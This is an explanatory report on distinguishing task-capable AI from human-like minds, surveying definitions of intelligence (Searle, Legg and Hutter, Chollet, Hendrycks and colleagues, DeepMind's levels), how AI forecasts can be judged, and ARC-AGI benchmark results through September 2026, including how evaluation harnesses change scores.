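# Task-capable AI and human-like minds: how the two are told apart, and how forecasts of AI milestones have fared

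## Doing a task and having a mind: the distinctions needed

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do things for which people use their intelligence, such as playing chess, translating a letter or proving a theorem. Since the field began around 1950, people have asked whether a machine that does such things well must have a mind at all like ours. They have also tried to predict when machines would be able to do particular tasks. The two are connected, because anyone who believes that a task takes a human-like mind will predict that no machine will do it until somebody has built such a mind.

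A pocket calculator can multiply 4,738 by 2,916 and show 13,816,008 before most people could start working it out on paper. It does this task better than almost anyone, as long as the numbers fit on its display.

A calculator does not multiply the way a person does. A person recalls multiplication tables from school, writes out rows of partial products, carries digits and adds up the rows, and makes mistakes such as forgetting a carry or misremembering seven times eight. The calculator's chip represents digits as patterns of electrical signals and finds the product by shifting and adding those patterns.

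Most people would say that it doesn't understand or experience anything. The philosopher John Searle said so in 1980, in a paper excerpted in MIT's *John R. Searle, “Minds, brains, and programs”* (2015). He wrote that his desk adding machine can calculate but has no intentionality, the philosophers' word for the way a mental state, such as a belief about hamburgers, is about something.

Each of these questions needs its own kind of evidence. A scored test shows how well a system does a task. Learning how it does the task requires examining its mechanism, or which problems it solves slowly and which mistakes it repeats. There is no agreed measurement for understanding or experience. In this report, a system is task-capable if it reaches a stated standard on one or more tasks, whatever goes on inside it. A human-like mind resembles ours in its processes, understanding or experience, and not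 only in its results.

### Human-level and human-like

A human-level system does a task as well as people do, while a human-like system works the way people do. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, complain that writers use the two terms interchangeably and point out that neither implies the other.

A calculator is far better than humans at arithmetic, but it is not human-like. The same is true of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue chose its moves by searching enormous numbers of possible continuations, while a grandmaster considers relatively few and relies on learned pattern recognition.

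The opposite case is less familiar, probably because such a program would be hard to sell. Imagine a program that subtracts like a seven-year-old. It fails to borrow across a zero about as often as children do, and it takes longest on the problems that take children longest. It would be useless as a calculator but might be a very good model of how children subtract. Some researchers build programs with a similar aim. ACT-R and Soar are two long-running "cognitive architectures", general designs for how memory, decision and action fit together in a mind. Subasioglu and Subasioglu note that much of the work in this tradition rests on data about human behaviour and brains.

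"Human-level" also leaves open which humans are meant. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, would settle this by giving the same tasks, instructions and tools to the system and to a large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The result is the percentage of those people whom the system outperforms. A headline could call a system human-level whether it beats half of them or 99%. Deep Blue, by contrast, was measured against one man. The framework deliberately leaves out human-likeness. It covers what a system can accomplish and makes no assumption about how it does so.

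### Strong and weak, narrow and general

Searle's 1980 paper introduced the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI", which have caused much confusion since. In weak AI, the computer is a tool for studying minds. A psychologist can write a theory as a program, run it, and test it more strictly than a theory in prose would allow. Strong AI is the claim that a computer with the right program is a mind and literally understands things. As Searle defined it, strong AI also holds that the program then explains how people do the same thing.

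Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. He is never described as eating or not eating the hamburger, but when asked whether he ate it, the program could use stored information about what usually happens in restaurants to answer no, as a person would. A believer in weak AI sees the program as a way to test an idea about how people follow stories, while a believer in strong AI holds that the program understood the story. Searle accepted the weak claim and attacked the strong one with the thought experiment that became known as the Chinese room.

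The terms "narrow" and "general", by contrast, do describe machines. A narrow system is competent in one area and a general system across many. *Generative AI vs. AGI* gives a practical test: if the setting or the job changes slightly, people typically have to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system before it works as well as it did. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, part of an Aalto University online course, gives the example of a chess program that beats human players but cannot recognise a face. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches people across a wide range of cognitive work, although definitions differ. Breadth is a matter of degree. It is also separate from reliability, as the Aalto course points out, since a system may attempt a hundred kinds of task and do many of them badly.

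Cross the two distinctions and every combination has an example, though one of them comes from a film.

| | Weak AI: the program is a tool or a model | Strong AI: the program has a mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow: competent in one area** | Schank's restaurant program, as a test of a theory about how people follow stories | The same program, for those who held that it literally understood the stories |
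| **General: competent across many areas** | A chatbot that translates, summarises and writes computer code, for a user who thinks of it as a tool | HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, for viewers who take its feelings to be real |

Popular accounts tend to leave out the top right-hand cell, a narrow machine with a mind, because in them a machine has to become very capable before the question of a mind comes up. But the cell already had a defender in Searle's day. He quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who wrote in 1979 that even thermostats, which are about as narrow as machines get, "can be said to have beliefs".

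Popular writing mostly reduces the table to a single scale from weak and narrow to strong and general. IBM's *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence* gives "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI and "strong AI" as another name for AGI. It counts ChatGPT as narrow because it treats text chat as a single task. *Can AI systems have free will?*, a philosophy paper from September 2026, uses the words in much the same way but cites chatbots as a sign that strong AI is becoming a reality. Neither text has at that point made any claim about whether chatbots understand language.

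Scholars make this mistake too. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) attributes to Searle a distinction between "general-purpose" and limited programs, then quotes the sentence in which he defines something else. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) treats AGI and strong AI as one concept and includes consciousness and emotions in the definition. By that definition, a machine that could do every job but felt nothing would not qualify. The Open University's *Machines, minds and computers* also brings in human-likeness. It defines weak AI as practical, perhaps narrow, systems that need not imitate mental processes, and strong AI as faithful copies of those processes.

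Other sources, including the Aalto course and the survey *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), keep the terms apart. The survey reserves "strong AI" for systems with real mental states and experiences, and "AGI" for broad capability. That usage is worth keeping, but a prediction about "strong AI" can be interpreted safely only after checking which sense its author meant.

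### Language models, benchmarks and harnesses

Much of the present argument concerns large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings a computer adjusts step by step during training. It is first trained to predict text, and its makers then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Researchers compare these systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Software called a harness gives the model the benchmark's problems, keeps its notes and carries out its actions.

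The harness can greatly affect a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In July 2026 OpenAI looked into why its model GPT-5.6 Sol played these games so badly. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record of play once it exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had long records summarised instead of cut. The same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

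That was a company testing its own product, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then found a similar gap for a newer model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects. With a harness that preserves its reasoning and compresses long conversations, the best score was 99.9%. Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it did this too. With the standard harness for both models, the scores were 7.8% for Sol and 62.7% for Astra, still a very large jump.

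Probably neither of Astra's scores, taken alone, is the real one. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under equal conditions, and the other harness to see what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test whole systems, including tools, partly because companies often do not disclose how the pieces fit together. They concede that this awkwardly makes a model seem to gain intelligence from the software around it, which is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

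### What makes a forecast possible to judge

A forecast that other people can judge afterwards has four parts. The milestone is the event that the forecaster expects, and the deadline is the date by which it should have happened. The resolution criterion is the rule, fixed in advance, that decides whether it did happen. The confidence is the probability that the forecaster gives it. Here is an invented example with all four:

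> By 31 December 2029, a computer will translate novels as well as a professional translator does. For each of ten new novels, three literary editors will compare an unedited machine translation with a professional one, without knowing which is which. The forecast comes true if the editors prefer the machine translation or call a draw in at least 15 of the 30 comparisons. The estimated probability is 80%.

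Without the milestone, the forecast would be something like "by the end of 2029 computers will have changed literary translation". That will no doubt be true in some way, but the editors would have nothing to check.

Without the deadline the forecast cannot fail. If no machine has managed it by 2040, its author can still ask for patience.

Suppose a forecast lacks only a criterion. In January 2030, one critic points to a thriller that sold well in machine translation, and another points to a comic novel whose machine translation lost every pun. Each is right by their own standard, so the forecaster can side with whichever one supports the forecast.

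A forecast without a probability is a less serious problem, because people can still mark it right or wrong, but they can't tell whether the forecaster was nearly certain or guessing. If the forecast includes a probability, they can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Our forecaster, who said 80%, gets (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the machine succeeds and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 each time. Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts, because even a good forecaster who says 80% should be wrong one time in five.

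In AI the criterion needs particular care, because the names of milestones are used so loosely. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions of AGI and related terms. One definition requires a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and another requires the automation of most of the tasks people are paid to do. Subasioglu and Subasioglu add that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly ties AGI to profits of more than 100 billion dollars. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" could come true under one of these definitions but not the others.

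Standards also change once a machine has met them. The Aalto course calls this the AI effect: electronic calculators and programs that read printed text counted as forms of artificial intelligence until they worked well enough to become ordinary. A written definition does not fully prevent this if its owner can rewrite it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 paper on how to adjudicate claims about AGI, objects that DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, a scale that grades systems by performance and breadth, has no set procedure for changing its levels or choice of benchmarks.

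A forecast that gives an exact score on a named benchmark can still be ambiguous. Suppose someone had predicted, without specifying a harness, that an AI system would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September 2026. Judged by Astra's results, the prediction was right with one harness and wrong with the other.

Forecasts about minds are even harder to judge. "By 2040 a computer will really understand what it reads" has a milestone and a deadline, but people who disagree about machine understanding share no criterion for deciding whether it has come true. The forecaster has to choose a task to stand in for understanding. If a machine then does that task the way Deep Blue played chess, the forecast will have come true without settling whether the machine understands what it reads.

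## Intelligence defined as performance across many tasks

Psychologists had been testing intelligence for decades before anyone tried to build it into a machine, and most definitions now used for AI are based partly on theirs. David Wechsler, whose tests became the standard ones, defined intelligence as a person's overall ability "to act purposefully, think rationally, and deal effectively with the environment". Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, quote this along with more than a dozen other psychologists' definitions. Wechsler's tests cover a narrower range of abilities than his definition, including vocabulary, arithmetic, short-term memory, picture completion and object assembly. The average IQ is set at 100, so a person's score shows their rank in a group, not how much they can do.

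In December 1994 the *Wall Street Journal* published a statement written by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson and signed by 52 experts. It calls intelligence "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas and learning quickly from experience. The statement lists a person's capacities, whereas Wechsler described what the person manages to do with them. It doesn't weight these capacities, so we can't use it to decide whether someone who reasons well but learns slowly is more intelligent than someone who learns quickly but reasons poorly.

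Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He inferred a general ability behind all of them, which he called *g*. A psychologist can estimate a person's *g* from a varied set of test scores, but only because many other people have taken the same tests. The correlations between tests are calculated across a group, so they can't be found by testing one person or one machine alone.

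### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at DeepMind, wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit a person, a fly or a chess computer. They looked for what the psychologists' definitions had in common and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of this definition mathematically.

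An agent is anything that receives signals and chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going. Chess is an environment in this sense, and so is guessing the toss of a coin for money. The agent isn't told the rules and has to find out what brings reward, much as a dog does with a trainer. Its universal intelligence is

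> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

where π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and the definition caps it at 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, halving it for each extra bit in the program needed to describe the environment. Their reason is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but an examiner would mark that answer wrong.

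Suppose that there are only three environments, all of them games with a left and a right button. In the first, the left button always pays. In the second, a press pays only if it switches from the button pressed just before. In the third, only the right button pays, and only after two presses of the left. The rewards in each game add up to 1 for perfect play, and the three games take programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. (Real programs would be far longer.)

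The first player is a brick resting on the left button. It scores 1 in the first game and 0 in the others, so its total is 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. The second player learns by trial and error, so it wastes some presses in every game and scores 0.6 in each. Its total is 0.6 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.525, slightly higher than the brick's.

But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The second and third games take longer to describe in a language with no short way to refer to earlier presses, while the third game might have the shortest description in a language designed around repeating sequences.

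| Description language | Left button pays | Switching pays | Left, left, right pays | Brick | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| Clumsy with earlier presses | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.4125 |
| Designed around sequences | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.525 |

In the second language the brick is more intelligent than the learner. Neither of them has changed.

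Legg and Hutter knew that their measure depends on the choice of language. Switching languages changes K by at most roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other, and they expected the effect on highly intelligent machines to be minor as long as the language was simple. But even 10 extra bits divide a weight by 1,024. Hutter was much more pessimistic eight years later, when he and Leike concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" because it depends on that choice.

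Some objections to the weighting apply whatever language is used. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100 bits. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

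Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every input. If someone had written one, they could add a few lines that go through all strings of digits in order and print the first one whose K is over a million bits. The extended program would be fairly short, say 100,000 bits, but it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

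People can search for ever shorter programs, but in general they cannot know whether they have found the shortest. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a usable test along these lines and noted that it was not straightforward. An older test, José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, replaces K with a quantity that is computable because it also counts running time. Its questions look like those in an ordinary IQ test, such as continuing the series a, d, g, j, but each has a calculated complexity.

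The formula gives sensible answers in clear cases. Deep Blue would score very low, since it excels in one environment and is useless in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter ranked it below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. They were less sure about people. Because human brains are adapted to human senses, Legg and Hutter thought a person might not score especially high compared with some learning algorithms.

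### Work, levels and the AGI Score

In practice, AI companies and researchers use definitions that replace the infinite set of environments with a list of things that people do. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most "economically valuable work". This definition appeals to a company, and wages provide a ready-made way to weight the tasks, but it leaves out tasks that nobody pays for. It also shifts over time, because work that a machine can do for almost nothing soon stops being valuable work for people, as happened with adding up columns of figures, which was once a job.

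In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object to using money as the measure, since the iPhone generates billions of dollars and is not generally intelligent. They reserve the name "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They point out that such a system could arrive at a different time from AGI.

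Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, grades AI systems by how well they perform compared with people, regardless of the processes behind that performance. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the scale, level 1, "Emerging", is about equal to an unskilled person. "Competent" begins at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. An adapted scale in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) puts Deep Blue and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, at Virtuoso Narrow. The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 were only Emerging AGI.

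To count as general, a system must also manage metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for clarification. The scale has only two levels of breadth, which makes it hard to tell a system that can do half of what people do from one that can do nearly all of it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the two-level split and proposed five levels of generality instead.

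Hendrycks and colleagues went further towards an actual test. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human abilities with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Psychologists developed the theory from more than a century of test results by looking at which scores rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and count a score of 100% as AGI.

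| Ability | One of the tasks | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle that falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list and reverse it | 2 | 4 |
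| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The 10 points for each ability are split among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, consists of deduction (2 points), induction (4), working out what other people know or think (2), planning (1) and adaptation (1), which includes the card-sorting task. GPT-5 got half marks for induction, nothing for adaptation and full marks for the other three.

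GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten abilities, including vision and hearing, because it could not take in or produce images and sound. GPT-5 scored zero on only one whole ability, long-term memory storage, but it also scored zero on parts of others. Neither model got any of the 4 points for avoiding made-up facts. A typical question for testing this is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, which never took place.

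The totals are less exact than they look. *A Definition of AGI* describes tasks and gives examples, but has no fixed set of questions or automatic scoring. Anyone can grade a system, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach different totals. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives GPT-5's total as 58%, not 57%. Both models are also old by now, so 57% does not measure the systems of late 2026, though *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still uses the 2025 scores.

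Equal weights are also a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues admit. They warn that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, takes this as a reason to doubt the checklist itself. A system that scores 90% on speed earns 9 points towards AGI, even if it can't retain anything new from one session to the next. How the scores are combined matters just as much. The total is an ordinary average, so strengths make up for weaknesses. Multiplying the ten scores together would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because at least one of its scores is zero.

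The list of abilities could also be different. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives sensory and motor ability half the total weight, because of evidence that the body is central to human cognition. A system with perfect marks for everything except sensory and motor ability, and none for those, would score 0.5 out of 1.

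Burnell and colleagues' 2026 framework compares a system with a representative sample of adults. It also uses ten faculties, but its list is different and includes attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. It doesn't combine the results into one score. Performance below the human median in any faculty counts as a significant weakness, however well the system does in the other nine. The published profiles are of hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that several of the faculties don't have good tests yet.

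### A system that has memorised every test

A system made up of every published test, all the correct answers and a fast search function would get a perfect score on any published IQ test. It would still fail Wechsler's definition, since it couldn't deal with anything that isn't on a test. Psychologists can usually infer a person's ability from a score, because someone who answers a wide range of hard questions can generally answer others as well. But Legg and Hutter pointed out in 2007 that a computer might be just a collection of special-purpose programs for IQ questions, "next to useless" for anything else.

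This system would score poorly on Legg and Hutter's own measure, which counts every computable environment, because its stored answers don't help in unpublished ones. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a much larger table, which holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything that anyone could say. Such tables quickly become too large to build. Even for one of the button games above, a table with a reply to every possible sequence of payments over 100 presses needs more than 10³⁰ entries. Legg and Hutter don't rely on this, though. They answer that if a gigantic table did succeed across a huge range of environments, it would be intelligent by their definition, regardless of how it worked.

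Ng's *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more examples of it. A system that relies on memorising can qualify, and so can a language model that can no longer learn. Ng also mentions pigeons that learned to classify images of breast tissue with up to 95% accuracy after 15 to 30 days of training. By this definition, the pigeons are intelligent about breast tissue, even though they can't do the rest of a pathologist's work.

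Whether a system that only retrieves stored answers meets OpenAI's definition depends on whether it is judged on actual work or on a test of that work. An accountant's clients bring new receipts every month, so such a system would soon fail at the job, but it could still do very well on a published set of accounting problems. *Levels of AGI* requires the ability to learn new skills, which should rule the system out as long as the examiner picks a skill that its stored answers don't cover.

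*A Definition of AGI* gives less protection than it seems to against systems trained for the test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the definition requires breadth across abilities but not transfer to unfamiliar conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues do warn that companies sometimes train their models on questions very like those in a test, and they advise evaluators to reword questions or use similar new ones. But this advice is not part of the definition, so a careless grader could ignore it. The best safeguard is probably the memory tasks, because a system cannot memorise in advance what someone will tell it later.

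Burnell and colleagues want test questions to be kept private and an independent party to check both the questions and the results. This guards against memorised answers, but a system could still have practised extensively on similar questions. François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, which is meant to count such practice against the system.

### Whether human test structure carries over to machines

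Even if all the questions are new and the system answers them honestly, the ten abilities that psychologists found in people may not be the right ten to test in a machine.

Human abilities tend to occur together. A person who can do calculus has spent years learning it, so their long-term memory must work reasonably well. This is why most intelligence tests can rely on what people know and can solve on the spot. As Legg and Hutter explain, a good learner will usually have learned a lot, so these tests measure learning ability indirectly. GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 for mathematics and 0 for storing new memories, a combination that would suggest a brain injury in a person. It had done its learning earlier, during training.

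Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that employers can't assume an AI system has the basic abilities they take for granted in people. Employers don't test whether an applicant can recognise objects in a cluttered room, for example, because nearly every adult can. Psychological tests also tend to be short and to appear in the text used to train language models. A model may therefore pass a test of understanding people's beliefs by matching it to similar tests, and then fail in a new situation.

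Prunty and colleagues rate how much each question in existing AI benchmarks demands of 18 capabilities, from working memory to communication, instead of giving AI systems human tests. They compare this to high jump, where knowing that an athlete clears two metres is more useful than knowing that she cleared 85% of her jumps at unknown heights. They profiled six AI systems and found larger differences between capabilities than between families of models. However, the 18 capabilities still come from research on people.

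There may be something like *g* among machines too. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that many AI capabilities rise with the amount of computing used in training. A model that is better at one thing would then tend to be better at others, as with people. But this pattern could mostly reflect how much money went into each model, and it doesn't show that machines' abilities divide up the way human ones do.

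The disagreement is sharpest about memory. Burnell and colleagues do not separate short-term from long-term memory, because those are mechanisms of the human brain, and ask only how well a system keeps track of information over time. Hendrycks and colleagues give working memory and long-term storage 10 points each. They call very long inputs and external search "capability contortions", workarounds that hide the lack of a real memory, and say they want to know whether a system has the underlying abilities that people have.

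An AI assistant might write everything down and reread its notes before each answer. If it could tell its owner what they had discussed on any day of the past year, Burnell and colleagues would have good reason to give it a high mark for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues might do the same if they graded only the answers, but they should hesitate given what they say about workarounds. They would be objecting to how the assistant remembers, which a definition based purely on performance is supposed to ignore.

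## Intelligence defined as learning new skills efficiently

A performance test gives the same mark to a person who learned chess in a year and a program that needed millions of games, as long as they play equally well. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that such a test measures the wrong thing, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data.

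His simplest example is a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good move. When a new situation comes up, the program finds the most similar stored one and makes the move stored with it. With enough stored situations, it can play the game extremely well. Storing more of them improves its play but doesn't make it better at learning something else.

OpenAI's program for the battle game Dota 2 could beat top players after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

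Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines, because a person who plays chess well must have learned to. This doesn't apply to Deep Blue, because its engineers did most of the learning. Chollet concluded that no single task can demonstrate intelligence, unless that task is to learn many new ones.

### Chollet's measure

For Chollet, intelligence is how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. For a single task, his measure comes down to

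> skill × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The last three quantities refer to the shortest program that does the task well enough. Prior knowledge is the share of that program that the system has from the start. Experience is the share it receives during training, counting only information that is relevant and new to it. The difficulty of generalising is the share still missing after training if the system has found only the shortest program that handles its training examples perfectly. The full measure averages the results over many tasks and gives more weight to tasks that people value more.

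Suppose Ana and a computer program both start playing a new card game and end up winning 90% of their games. Ana knows a few similar games and practises for one evening. The program's developers wrote half the strategy into it, and it has practised on nearly every kind of hand it will be dealt.

| | Ana | Program |
|---|---:|---:|
| Skill | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Difficulty of generalising | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Prior knowledge | 0.1 | 0.5 |
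| Experience | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| **Result** | 0.9 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = **1.35** | 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = **0.1** |

Ana's result is more than 13 times the program's, though the difference can't be seen by watching them play. Slow learning also lowers the score. If the program has to see a hand a hundred times before it learns anything from it, all hundred times count as experience, whereas only the first counts for a learner who got the point immediately.

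Like Legg and Hutter's formula, this one depends on shortest programs, which no method can find in every case. Chollet therefore recommended the simpler approach of comparing systems that start with similar knowledge to see which reaches a set level of skill with less experience.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. The doubt seems reasonable, because a judge of 60 may learn new subjects more slowly than she did at 20, but few people would call her less intelligent about the law.

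In *Defining Intelligence* (2024), Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai define intelligence, in both people and machines, as the greatest capacity to reach new goals. Psychologists distinguish intelligence from achievement, which is what someone has learned through teaching and practice, such as how to spell. Developers train AI systems on large amounts of material that often resembles the tests, so Gignac and Szodorai concluded that the evidence so far pointed to achievement or expertise more than to intelligence. Unlike Chollet, they don't adjust for experience, so two systems that solve the same truly new problem would count as equally capable, even if one had needed far more training.

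The computer scientist Pei Wang has long defined intelligence as adapting to one's environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system has limited processing power, must answer in time, and may face a kind of problem it has never met. A chess program that could search every possible game to the end would play perfectly, but it would not need intelligence in Wang's sense. Chollet leaves computing power and time out of his formula, though he lists both as possible additions. A system that needed a warehouse full of chips and a week of computation to learn a rule from three examples could therefore do well by Chollet's measure, though it would look much less impressive by Wang's definition.

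### What a solver sees

Chollet's paper introduced a test now called ARC-AGI-1. The solver sees about three pairs of coloured grids, each pair showing an input and the correct output. In one puzzle, a red shape moves across the grid until it touches a blue one. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input, choosing the size of the output grid and filling in every cell. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

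The puzzles use no words or facts about the world. They assume only the basic ideas that, according to one theory in developmental psychology, people are born with. These include small numbers, simple geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers shouldn't help.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, looks like the first test but often requires applying several rules in sequence. People take about 30 seconds to solve an average puzzle in the first test and 300 seconds in the second, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the third test.

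ARC-AGI-3 consists of games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level is easy and introduces the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the human baseline number of moves by the system's number of moves and squaring the result. If the baseline is 10 moves, a system that needs 20 gets 25% for that level and one that needs 50 gets 4%. ARC Prize stops the attempt after those 50 moves. Later levels count for more, and the time a system spends thinking doesn't affect the score.

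This is close to Chollet's idea, with experience measured in moves. But it only counts experience from the first move of the game.

### How good people are at the tests

ARC-AGI-1 began without a careful human baseline. Chollet wrote only that a typical person could solve most of the evaluation puzzles. In *H-ARC*, LeGris and Vong (2024) later tested 1,729 people on the 800 public puzzles. Average accuracy was 76.2% on the training puzzles and 64.2% on the evaluation puzzles.

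For the second test, ARC Prize brought volunteers to a conference room, where each worked alone at a computer. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports 407 participants, who received $115 to $150 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved.

For the third, 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games, with ten people on each game. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people completed each one, not that a typical person would complete them all. For many of the games, though, six or more of the ten people succeeded.

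The baseline for the score is the median result among people who completed the level, so those who got stuck don't affect it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes an earlier, stricter baseline set by the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize's revised paper lists the launch score of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 as 0.50% instead of 0.25%.

### Scores from 2020 to September 2026

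| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Best competition entry | about 20% |
| | 2024 | Best competition entry | 53.5% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| | By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
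| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, harness that keeps its reasoning | 99.9% |

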